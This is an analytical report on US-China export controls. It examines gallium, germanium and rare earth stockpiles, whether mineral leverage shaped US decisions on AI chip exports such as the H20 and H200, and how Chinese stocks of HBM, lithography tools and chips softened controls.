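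For gallium, the model depends heavily on idle plants. At 2.6 times the old price, it predicts that producers outside China will add supply equal to almost half of what the rest of the world used to consume. The price passed that level in 2025, but those producers made nine tonnes, the same as in 2024. Without the extra supply, the shortfall in a true cutoff would be about 86% instead of 39.5%, so the upper end of the loss estimate is the better guide.

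Either figure is far larger than the cost of holding the metal. At 5% interest, financing a year's worth of American use would cost about $2 million a year. If the stock prevented a loss of $3.1 billion, it would be worth that interest even if the chance of a full cutoff were one in 1,500 each year. The metal's price could also fall, costing the holder about $35 million, so the chance of a cutoff would need to be higher to justify the stock, but still not high.

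This comparison somewhat overstates how far the stock would go, because the United States also uses gallium in imported products. CSIS estimates that American gallium consumption could be as high as 200 tonnes a year once imported wafers, magnets and LEDs are included, and a stock of raw metal would not replace those products.

### What softened the blow

Rerouted trade was the main protection for gallium buyers. The Takshashila Institution's *Sand Slipping Through Fingers*, an Indian assessment of the controls, proposes judging them partly by whether they cut American consumption sharply. By the end of 2025, the controls had failed that test. Stocks helped early on, when Chinese suppliers halted shipments while they applied for licences, and stocks in Japan, Germany and Canada probably supplied part of what the United States imported later. No published figure distinguishes metal drawn from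 those stocks from smuggled metal.

Some buyers outside the United States fared worse. South Korean companies waited months for licences, and China's commerce ministry refused some applications. Henkel, a German adhesives maker, ran short of antimony and declared force majeure on its deliveries. China had not banned antimony exports to Germany, so licensing and its side effects were enough to interrupt a large company's business.

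Gallium recycling helps only while new metal keeps arriving, because most of the scrap is offcuts and residue from making wafers. Japan's refiners get about 40% of their raw material from such scrap and 60% from new Chinese metal. If a refiner processes 100 kilograms, gets 40 back as scrap and then receives no new metal, the next three rounds will have 40, 16 and about six kilograms. Germanium recycling is less constrained because recyclers can also recover the metal from old military lenses and waste from fibre production, but nobody publishes how much they get.

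Some buyers reduced their use of the restricted materials. One optics company told Reuters it had halved its germanium use in 18 months by substituting other materials, and had also raised its prices. Zinc selenide and a type of infrared glass can replace germanium in some lenses if the lenses are redesigned. Some chipmakers are replacing gallium arsenide with indium phosphide, but indium phosphide is also in short supply.

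To stop the leaks, China would have had to restrict sales to every country, because the metal was leaking through countries it still supplied. It came closer to that in 2026, when it restricted sales to Japan, one of the main refiners of gallium for American buyers. If every route had closed, American users would have had two months of visible stock, or perhaps six months including traders' metal. They could also have recycled metal, but less than half would have remained after each cycle. Defence suppliers would have been worst off because they have few substitutes, the Pentagon had no gallium to give them, and China has never relaxed its ban on sales to military users.

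### New refineries

Stocks are supposed to last until somebody else produces the metal. Several companies have announced plans to recover gallium at alumina refineries outside China.

| Project | Planned output, tonnes a year | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| Alcoa, Wagerup, Australia | 100 | Construction has begun |
| METLEN, Greece | 50 | 2027, with pilot production under way |
| Stade refinery, Germany | 40 | 2027 |
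| Rio Tinto, Quebec | 40 | No date |
| Pavlodar, Kazakhstan | 15 | Second half of 2026 |

Together these would make 245 tonnes a year, well over the 159 China supplied to the rest of the world in 2022. But S&P Global expects demand to grow about 12% a year to 2030, and at that rate 159 tonnes in 2025 would become 280. As of September 2026 the West was still waiting for its own production, and China still made 98.9% of new gallium and 68.6% of germanium, according to estimates from the consultancy Project Blue, reported by Kitco.

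The Pentagon gave $29.9 million in November 2025 to a demonstration plant in Louisiana that will recover gallium from industrial waste. MTM Critical Metals planned to start extracting gallium from scrap in Texas in early 2026. For germanium, the Belgian refiner Umicore is working with a Congolese company that processes old mining waste. The most obvious American site is Nyrstar's zinc smelter in Clarksville, Tennessee, where the company planned a $150 million plant for both metals. Nyrstar put the project on hold in October 2023, two months after China's controls began.

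The first large refineries are due in 2027, at least three and a half years after the controls began in August 2023. American factories would use about 66 tonnes of gallium in that time, but had only about three tonnes in stock. At the average 2023 import price of $365 a kilogram, 66 tonnes would have cost $24 million, less than the Pentagon has since given the Louisiana demonstration plant. A government would have had to buy the gallium before the controls began, and slowly, because 66 tonnes was a tenth of a year's world output.

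Besides China's idle capacity, new producers have to contend with limited access to the resin that pulls gallium out of the liquid in an alumina refinery. Sunresin, a Chinese company, makes as much as 90% of this resin, and industry sources told CSIS that exports stopped after China put the extraction technique on its control list in January 2025. Other methods work but cost more. MTM is negotiating a minimum price with its main customer to guard against a price collapse, and CSIS wants governments to offer similar guarantees, backed by stockpile purchases.

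## Have mineral controls and reserves changed decisions on AI chip exports?

Chinese mineral controls have changed at least one American decision on AI chips, according to the officials who made it. In July 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the sales were part of a deal for rare earth magnets. Gallium seems to have mattered much less than rare earths. There is no sign that a reserve affected either government's choices, and the United States held too little in reserve to test whether one could.

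### Two years of moves

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Extends chip controls to more tools and to high-bandwidth memory | Bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs and requires licences for the H20 | Requires licences for seven rare earths and magnets made with them |
| May 2025 | Cuts tariffs after talks in Geneva, then restricts chip-design software | Cuts tariffs, but delivers magnets slowly |
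| June–July 2025 | Lifts the software restriction and promises H20 licences after talks in London | Approves more magnet exports |
| September–October 2025 | Extends its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed firms | Extends its rare earth controls to five more elements and to some foreign-made goods |
| November 2025 | Suspends the subsidiaries rule for a year | Suspends the October rules and the gallium ban for a year |
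| January 2026 | Opens the way to sales of Nvidia's stronger H200 | No matching move |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese use of AI chips in overseas data centres, but extends the suspension of the subsidiaries rule | Threatens countermeasures, but extends its own suspensions into January 2027 |

The first exchange suggests that gallium alone gave Beijing little influence over chip policy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its rules on 2 December 2024 in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), and China announced its gallium ban the next day. Washington relaxed no chip controls on China over the next four months, and in April it added the H20 limits. This evidence is imperfect because a new president took office in January and American firms could still get gallium through other countries.

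Rare earths had a faster effect. China began requiring licences to export seven of them on 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every trading partner. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which go into the high-performance magnets in electric cars and missiles, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains. In May Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week because it ran short of magnets.

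The terms of the May talks in Geneva show that American negotiators cared more about rare earths than gallium. Both sides cut their tariffs by 115 percentage points, and the White House (2025) announced that China would also suspend or remove the non-tariff measures it had taken since 2 April. This covered the rare earth licensing rules but not the gallium ban, which was already five months old. American buyers of gallium waited another six months for relief.

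Magnets still arrived slowly after Geneva. In June, Lutnick told CNBC that China was "slow-rolling" them and that the United States had responded with countermeasures, CNN reported. One was a licence requirement for chip-design software, which Washington lifted in early July, after the London talks, once it had an agreement on magnets. By Lutnick's account, then, the United States had imposed a control on chip technology in response to a shortage of magnets.

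### The H20 and the magnets

Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay under the performance limits on sales to China. It forecast that the new licence requirement would cut its revenue by $15 billion, according to GDN Online. On 14 July 2025 Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would come soon. Lutnick explained the next day, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets", but gave no details, according to The Japan Times.

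Lutnick was more specific on 23 July, telling Bloomberg TV that the United States had offered to remove the H20 controls in exchange for looser Chinese limits on magnet exports (Export Compliance Daily, *Lutnick*, 2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also called the H20 controls "a negotiating chip" used in Geneva and London. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) quoted both men in a protest letter to Lutnick, arguing that such bargaining signals that security controls are for sale.

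This is the best evidence in the sequence, because two cabinet members who negotiated with China publicly gave the same explanation. But they also had a motive to give it, since Congress was attacking the decision and a trade is easier to defend than a favour to Nvidia. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) objected that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese chipmakers could produce, and Senator Shaheen (2025) asked Lutnick what, if anything, the administration had obtained in return.

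The Trump administration had other reasons to allow H20 sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump a few days before the announcement. On CNBC, Lutnick pointed out that the Biden administration had allowed China to buy the chips the year before, according to a partial transcript on Wccftech. In August the Trump administration agreed to take 15% of Nvidia's revenue from the sales, an arrangement unrelated to magnets. In a Fortune (2025) article, Ray Wang of the research firm Futurum Group still attributed the licences to the trade talks. The dispute over magnets probably brought the H20 into those talks, and Nvidia's lobbying made it easier for the administration to allow the sales.

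The concession mattered less to Beijing than the argument in Washington implied. Within weeks, Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the H20, which they would be unlikely to do if China badly needed the chip. China may have valued the precedent of the United States trading away a security control more than the chip itself.

### The subsidiaries rule

American companies need a licence to sell controlled goods to firms on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Until September 2025, a listed firm could often buy through a subsidiary that was not on the list. The Affiliates Rule closed this gap by extending the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed firms, counting their stakes together. A company is covered, for example, if two listed firms each own 30% of it.

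The rule took effect on 29 September, and on 9 October China announced its broadest rare earth controls so far. They covered five more elements (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), some processing technology, and some battery and graphite materials. They also applied to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, an approach the United States had long used in its chip controls. This time Beijing aimed partly at the chip industry. Officials were to review case by case any application for rare earths meant for logic chips of 14 nanometres or below, or for memory with 256 layers or more.

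Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and settled the trade truce. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists China's promises, which include ending retaliation against American chip companies and effectively removing its "current and proposed" controls on critical minerals. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *US trade deal with China update* (2025), the administration also confirmed in the White House document that it would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year.

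BIS gave no reason for suspending its affiliates rule in either *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) or *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the suspension as an exchange for China's suspension of its rare earth curbs. The dates support this account, because both governments suspended their rules for a year and then extended the suspensions to the same day.

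Minerals were one of several sources of pressure. The day after the Affiliates Rule took effect, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker whose Chinese owner was on the Entity List. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in Guangdong, and carmakers warned that they would run out of its simple, cheap chips. The truce covered those shipments as well as tariffs, soybeans and the chemicals used to make fentanyl, so nobody can say how much of the American concession was made in return for rare earths.

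It is also hard to measure how much the United States gave up. BIS expected the suspension to spare exporters only 245 licence applications over the year. That estimate doesn't include lost sales, and many companies would have stopped selling to the affected subsidiaries instead of applying.

The United States received less than the White House announced. Fortune (2025) reported in November that China had agreed to issue general licences, which cover repeated shipments, for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite going to American users and their suppliers. China kept its April 2025 licensing system for the seven rare earths. A year after the truce, Chinese rare earth exports to the United States were still about 75% below their pre-control level, according to CSIS figures cited in CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示*.

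Magnets show the same pattern. China exported a record 41,892 tonnes in the first eight months of 2026, but only 9.6% went to the United States, the lowest share in the series, according to *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026). One explanation comes from Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, who said in The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* that Beijing has learned to fulfil its side of a promise step by step.

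### The H200

Washington's largest chip concession has the weakest link to minerals. In January 2026 BIS ended its policy of refusing nearly all licences for chips like Nvidia's H200 and began to judge applications case by case, under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations a second × length in bits of the numbers processed

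The H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. That is under the new ceiling of 21,000 and more than six times the H20's figure. An exporter has to certify that the exports will not make American customers wait longer for chips, and an independent laboratory has to test the chips in the United States. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to American customers.

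BIS said the change was needed to preserve American leadership in AI and did not mention minerals. Trump had announced the policy in December 2025 and said that the government would take 25% of the proceeds. The only evidence that minerals influenced the decision is that it came five weeks after the truce began, when neither side wanted to upset it. This evidence is weak because Nvidia had been asking for the sales throughout.

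### Three summits and a new chip rule

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described the first meeting as the start of a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In September the two sides extended the truce, but only to 10 January 2027.

On 15 November, Washington tightened its controls with a BIS rule on Chinese companies' use of American AI chips in other countries' data centres. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this unusual wording as a sign of a split inside the government. Politico reported that Bessent, who had called the H20 controls a negotiating chip in 2025, pushed the new rule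 through, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*.

The rule requires a supplier to get a licence before shipping AI chips to any data centre that the supplier knows will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That equals about 760 H200s, a small cluster by AI companies' standards. The rule also applies to chips already installed if the data centre later rents them to such customers. Separately, it requires licences for AI chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for American-headquartered companies.

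Chinese companies stood to lose a lot from US restrictions on remote access to AI chips. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented overseas computing could make up a quarter of China's AI capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. On 17 November China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

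Beijing could easily have retaliated by letting the pause on its gallium ban expire ten days later, with no new announcement, but it extended the pause. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times (*China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, 2026) that China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but retained a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further. The newspaper adds that Xi wants calm relations before a leadership congress in 2027.

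Trump's behaviour gave Beijing another reason to wait. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* cites American media reports that he had put off tougher chip limits before the summit. He told reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." He has also suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Huang, the strongest American advocate of such sales, had resigned during a scandal in mid-November. He returned to Nvidia with Trump's help the day before China extended the pause.

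### How good is the evidence for each concession?

| American concession | What officials said they received | Evidence that minerals were the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting the design-software limits, July 2025 | Faster delivery of magnets | On the record: Lutnick said slow deliveries had prompted the countermeasures |
| Return of H20 sales, July 2025 | Looser limits on magnet exports | On the record, from Lutnick and Bessent |
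| Suspending the subsidiaries rule, November 2025 | Suspension of the October rare earth rules, general licences for minerals, and relief for American chip firms | On the record as part of a package; the share due to minerals is inferred |
| Case-by-case review of H200 sales, January 2026 | A share of the revenue | Inferred from timing, and weak |
| Extending the subsidiaries suspension, November 2026 | No reason given | Inferred from matching dates, and fairly strong |
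| Delaying tougher chip limits, November 2026 | Goodwill before the Shenzhen summit | Press reports of the delay; a mineral motive is inferred |

Officials have cited only magnets and rare earths on the record as a reason to ease a chip control. The November 2025 package included gallium and germanium, but only as part of a longer list.

### Would stocks of chip materials have changed the outcome?

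A gallium stockpile would not have kept the H20 out of the deal. The United States made that trade while China's gallium ban was still in force, and received no gallium in return. American factories used about as much gallium in 2025 as the year before, so no industry was pressing the government to make whatever concessions would end the ban. Helium played no part because China had not yet restricted it and Qatar was still shipping it.

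A magnet reserve, by contrast, might have let American negotiators hold out for Chinese magnets without offering chips in return. If the United States had held six months' supply when China's licensing requirement began on 4 April 2025, the reserve would have lasted until 4 October even with no deliveries. The negotiators would have had almost four months' supply left when they arrived in London in June, and more than eleven weeks' supply left when Nvidia announced the return of the H20.

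The same six-month stock would have run out five days before China announced its October rules. If a quarter of normal deliveries had continued, it would have lasted eight months (6 / 0.75), until early December, after the Busan meeting. These figures overstate how long the stock would have lasted, because some of the magnets in a reserve would not have fitted anyone's motors.

A six-month supply of magnets would not have been an enormous purchase. The United States bought about 4,000 tonnes from China in the first eight months of 2026, and six months at that rate is 3,000 tonnes, though buyers would probably have wanted more before the controls. Holding a six-month supply would cost the United States only part of the $90 million a year that the IEA estimated for all its members.

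Yttrium, which toolmakers use to protect etching chambers, was probably the chip material most worth stockpiling. China began requiring export licences for it and six other rare earths in April 2025, it keeps well as an oxide, and fabs have few alternatives. But no official has named yttrium as the reason for a chip concession, and a reserve of it would not have helped carmakers that had run out of magnets.

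China's October 2025 rules could have caused problems even for a country with large stockpiles. China claimed authority over foreign-made products containing Chinese rare earths, so an American firm that built a machine from stockpiled Chinese metal might have needed Beijing's permission to export it. Beijing would have struggled to enforce the requirement, but a company that still needed Chinese supplies could not safely ignore it. Stockpiling metal refined outside China would have avoided the problem.

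Gallium could matter more in the next round if Beijing lets its ban return in retaliation for the data-centre rule. Stockpiling a year's supply would be a cheap way to weaken that threat, though the ban did not sway chip policy the first time.

### The case for reserves

Lutnick's account supports using reserves to protect chip controls. If Washington allowed H20 sales because it needed magnets, a stockpile of magnets would have given it the option to refuse. A stockpile would also help a future government that wanted to keep the subsidiaries rule or restrict more chips, because Chinese retaliation would do less damage at first. The House Democrats' objection to negotiating over security controls also supports stockpiling, since a country under less pressure has less reason to negotiate over them.

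None of the American reserves was designed to protect chip export controls. Such a reserve would have to hold magnets and heavy rare earths for carmakers and weapons makers, with little for chip companies. Project Vault comes closest, because manufacturers have been asking it for magnets.

The November 2026 rule counts against this argument, because the United States tightened a major chip control with no public sign that it had a useful magnet reserve. Supporters of reserves can reply that the administration had just delayed other limits, and that BIS will decide licences under the new rule case by case, so it could quietly grant them if mineral shipments stop. The first licence decisions will be better evidence than the rule itself.

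### The case for refineries

China's restrictions have already outlasted any reserve the United States could plausibly have built. If rare earth imports had stayed 75% below normal for the 20 months since April 2025, covering the shortfall would have required a reserve equal to 15 months of normal imports (0.75 × 20). American buyers have found some supplies elsewhere, so the actual need was smaller, but a six-month reserve would probably not have been enough.

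Pentagon policy shows how much American industry still depends on Chinese processing. In July 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to stop granting most waivers for Chinese minerals from 1 January. Officials later told large contractors that they could still get waivers in urgent cases, because suppliers warned that they couldn't otherwise deliver missiles, ammunition and engines for the war with Iran. *Pentagon Quietly Tells Contractors Chinese Minerals Are Still Welcome* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) recounts this, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December.

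China does about 60% of the mining and 91% of the refining of rare earths used in magnets, and makes 94% of permanent magnets. More mines would therefore help little without plants to process the ore. Three American companies each plan a factory to make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year, and together these would make about five times what the United States now buys directly from China. But the IEA estimates that, even in 2035, well under 20% of magnet demand outside China would be met by the projects announced there.

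Tripp Hornick, a supply chain consultant who has advised four administrations, makes a related objection to reserves. He said of rebuilding depleted stocks that "it is currently impossible to source while wholly excluding China". A new reserve would therefore contain some Chinese metal at first.

Stockpiles and refineries work best together. Refineries outside China would reduce dependence in the long run, but they would do little to help a president who must decide on chip exports this winter. A magnet factory also needs refined dysprosium and terbium, so a new factory would still depend on China without a refinery elsewhere.

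### The case for fewer controls

Another argument is that new chip controls provoke the embargoes that reserves are meant to protect against, so a government can avoid the expense of reserves by imposing fewer controls. China's gallium licensing, its gallium ban and its October 2025 rules each followed new export controls by the United States or its allies. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the MATCH Act, an American bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, is likely to be "a pretty big red line" for Beijing.

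China has answered some chip controls with mineral controls, but the pattern has exceptions. Its most effective measure, the April 2025 rare earth licences, followed Trump's tariffs, so a government that dropped every chip control could still face such licences over trade. In late November the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, according to VOA (2026), and China again reserved the right to respond. The data-centre rule was a major chip control, yet it had drawn no mineral embargo by early December.

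The United States suspended its subsidiaries rule and allowed sales of the H200, yet rare earth shipments stayed far below their old level. This weakens the claim that Washington can restore supplies by easing its chip controls. China's export licensing also remains in place after each American concession, which gives Beijing leverage in the next negotiation and an informal veto over American controls.

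Still, the argument is persuasive against marginal controls. A rule that does little to slow Chinese AI but causes a magnet shortage does more harm than good, whatever the state of the reserves. The subsidiaries rule may have been an example because of its timing, since officials introduced it a month before a summit and withdrew it six weeks later.

The truce expires on 10 January, and the pause on the gallium ban ends on 27 January. Overseas data centres have 90 days from 19 November, until about 17 February, to get their licences. If the gallium ban returned on 27 January and no gallium arrived by other routes, the nine weeks of stock that American users held at the end of 2025 would last until about the end of March.

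## How far have China's own stockpiles softened controls on chips and chipmaking tools?

Stocks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) kept Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, supplied for more than a year after Washington banned HBM sales to China in December 2024. Those stocks were running out in 2026, before Chinese memory makers were ready to replace them. Stockpiled tools last longer, because a machine bought before a ban can go on making chips for years. Nearly all of these stockpiles belong to companies, unlike China's state metal reserves, though the state funds many of the buyers.

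### Why notice invites buying ahead

Governments rarely impose an export control overnight. They negotiate with allies, drafts leak, and the final rule usually gives exporters some weeks to comply. Suppose a buyer uses *u* units a month, its suppliers can ship at most *k*, and it has *n* months' notice. If it buys everything it can, its stock will last

T = *n* × (*k* / *u* − 1)

months after a complete ban. If suppliers can ship three times what the buyer uses, each month of notice gives it two months of cover. The suppliers have every reason to help, since they are about to lose the customer.

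The formula assumes that the goods keep their value in storage, and they do so to very different degrees.

| Product | What reduces the value of a stock | Reported Chinese stock |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography scanners | Breakdowns, if parts and servicing stop | 343 immersion scanners from ASML by early 2026 |
| Spare parts | Each repair uses some up | No public figure |
| HBM | Chip production, and new chips that need newer memory | 13 million stacks bought before the ban |
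| Nvidia chips | Newer chips do the same work with less electricity | No public total |
| Photoresist | It expires within three to 12 months | One to two months, according to a rumour |

### Tools

China's imports of chipmaking tools rose and fell with the timing of export controls. In the first seven months of 2023, after the American controls of October 2022, they came to $18 billion, down from $21.6 billion a year earlier, according to Mobile World Live. Japan's controls began in late July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, but the Netherlands allowed deliveries of approved machines until January 2024 (Apricitas, *The US-China Chip War is Escalating*). Imports for the whole year reached nearly $40 billion, according to Evertiq's *China spent $40bn on chip gear in 2023 to avoid US sanctions*, so about $22 billion must have arrived in the last five months. That is $4.4 billion a month,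 up from $2.6 billion a month from January to July.

Some of those machines went straight into new fabs. Evertiq cites a study of 48 Chinese chipmakers that found the country's output could more than double in five to seven years. Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War?*, argued that the setback to advanced Chinese chipmaking was also smaller than expected because the United States had granted licences surprisingly freely since October 2022.

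Chinese chipmakers kept buying in 2024, legally spending $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers, 66% more than in 2022, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*. China provided 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue that year, Caixin Global (2025) reported.

The most important purchases were immersion scanners, which print finer patterns by putting a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The Dutch company ASML makes most of them. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group, estimates that Chinese chipmakers bought 343 from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. About 270 are NXT:1980i machines, an older model that can still make 7-nanometre-class chips if the fab exposes some layers several times. The estimate includes about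 90 bought in 2024 and 89 in 2025. Tom's Hardware could not confirm these annual figures from ASML's accounts, but China's share of the company's system sales was unusually high in both years.

Buying ahead is only part of the reason the controls have had a softer effect on Chinese fabs. The Netherlands required export licences for ASML's newer scanners from September 2023 and for the older NXT:1980i a year later, but Chinese fabs apparently bought as many in 2025 as in 2024 because the Dutch government could still approve individual sales. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 14% in the second quarter of 2026. Fabs that have already bought years' worth of machines need fewer new ones, but demand from AI chipmakers elsewhere also pushed the share down.

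One NXT:1980i could support more than 100,000 chips a year comparable to Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI processor in 2025, according to *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026), a Russian summary of the same estimate. The research group Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, which would occupy about 15 scanners at that rate. China needs its other scanners for phone chips, memory and much else, and the figure assumes that the rest of the fab's equipment can keep up. Even so, the limit on Huawei's output is memory, not scanners.

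### Turning a memory stock into AI chips

The US Commerce Department announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China between those dates, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), which counts 13 million stacks from all suppliers. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* values the 7 million at more than $1 billion. Samsung had plenty to sell because it had failed to win orders from Western AI chipmakers. Chinese companies had been stocking up even before the announcement because the press had discussed a ban for months, Tom's Hardware reported in 2024.

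Each 910C uses eight memory stacks, so Patel and colleagues divide 13 million stacks by eight to get about 1.6 million chips. This is an upper limit, because some of the memory went to other companies and some packages fail in assembly. Epoch AI accounts for both when it estimates how many 910Cs Huawei could still make from its stock at the start of 2026.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
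| Memory bought before the ban | 13 million stacks × 16 GB | 208 million GB |
| Huawei's share | × 80% | 166.4 million GB |
| Memory in chips made in late 2024 and 2025 | 300,000 910Bs × 64 GB + 610,000 910Cs × 128 GB | 97.3 million GB |
| Memory used, including failed packages | ÷ 80% | 121.6 million GB |
| Memory left | 166.4 million − 121.6 million | 44.8 million GB |
| Working 910Cs it could still supply | ÷ 128 GB × 80% | 280,000 |

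The answer depends heavily on two assumptions, the 80% share and the 80% packaging yield. If either were 70%, the stock would support only 150,000 more chips, and if either were 90%, it would support 410,000. Epoch AI adds 150,000 chips because it assumes that Huawei also used smuggled memory in 2025 and so saved some of its stock, but it calls the smuggling estimate highly speculative.

Huawei had judged that it had enough HBM in storage for a year's production, according to CSIS sources cited by TrendForce, and by Epoch AI's figures the stockpile lasted somewhat longer. The company also held more than 2.9 million processor dies that TSMC had made for it in violation of American controls. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without those dies.

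Newer chips may not be able to use stockpiled memory. Most of the stockpile is HBM2E, an older type of high-bandwidth memory, in 16 GB stacks, while the smaller version of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT needs four 24 GB stacks. Huawei therefore has to use the old memory in the older 910C.

### Nvidia chips and photoresist

Chinese internet companies stockpiled chips too. In November 2023, a month after the United States tightened its limits, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had enough Nvidia H800s for at least a couple more generations of its AI model. Few other firms have disclosed this much about their stocks, and no reliable national total exists.

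These chips still work years later, but they become expensive to run compared with newer ones. Nvidia says its Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of its predecessor, Blackwell, which is itself newer than the H800. A stockpile loses value more slowly in China, where the alternatives are weaker. The H800 is an H100 with slower links between chips, and Epoch AI puts the Ascend 950DT at about half the H100's arithmetic speed, so an H800 that Tencent stored in 2023 can still be faster than Huawei's newest processor.

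Photoresist expires too soon for a fab to buy far ahead. High-end grades last three to six months according to TrendForce (2025), or six to twelve months according to a columnist quoted by Asia Times.

In July 2026 a rumour spread in China that four Japanese companies had stopped taking orders for the most advanced photoresists and that fabs had only one to two months' supply. The Chinese news site Huxiu checked customs records and found that China had imported more than 8,900 tonnes of photoresist from Japan between January and May, with no sudden drop. One version of the rumour claimed that imports of chip-grade photoresist had fallen by 95% to 111 tonnes in the first quarter. A fall that large would have cut the total by about 2,100 tonnes, which would be hard to miss. But the records don't list the most advanced grades separately, and fabs use so little of those that a halt might not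 show. The claim that fabs had only one to two months' supply remains unconfirmed.

Japan has slowed these sales without stopping them. About a year ago it began to require a licence for each export of photoresists for extreme ultraviolet scanners and for ArF scanners, which include the immersion machines above. It also lengthened reviews from 30 to 90 days, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc chỉ tự sản xuất được 3% vật liệu quang khắc*. If the rumours about stocks are right, a fab would run out before its review ended unless it had applied well in advance.

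### What happened as the memory ran out

Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to rise from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026. Half of the 2026 chips are the 950PR, a version that uses slower memory related to the kind in phones, so the increase alone doesn't show that the ban has failed.

| Huawei AI chips in 2026 | Memory | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory | 750,000 |
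| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Only 750,000 of Huawei's chips have HBM, slightly fewer than in 2025, and more than half of those depend on old stock. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output for the year will have less than 4% of the computing power that Nvidia ships.

Rising prices suggest that the memory shortage is real. Huawei's quoted price for the 950DT rose by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than $37,000 (China Economic Review, *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits*, 2026). In November a Shenzhen broker said a unit of HBM3E, a newer type of high-bandwidth memory, cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier (Stan, *HBM smuggling*, 2026). If a unit is one stack, the four in a 950DT would cost about $16,000. Huawei has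 told some customers to find the memory themselves.

Beijing anticipated a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the 2025 trade talks, Patel and colleagues report, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax its HBM controls but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. They asked while China still had HBM in stock, when a refusal would do the least harm. The United States has kept the ban.

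### How far domestic production has filled the gap

Chinese memory makers have not replaced imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CXMT, the country's largest producer of working memory, is about to start making HBM3E even though only 20% to 30% of its output works, according to Hess (2026, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*). Tom's Hardware reported in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that no Chinese company could make HBM in volume as of late November. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM therefore looks optimistic, and an earlier AI Frontiers estimate of about 600,000 looks much more so. Alibaba and Cambricon are testing CXMT's HBM3E and could use it in products in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. CXMT probably has little commercial reason to hurry, since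 it made 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in nine months, mostly from ordinary memory.

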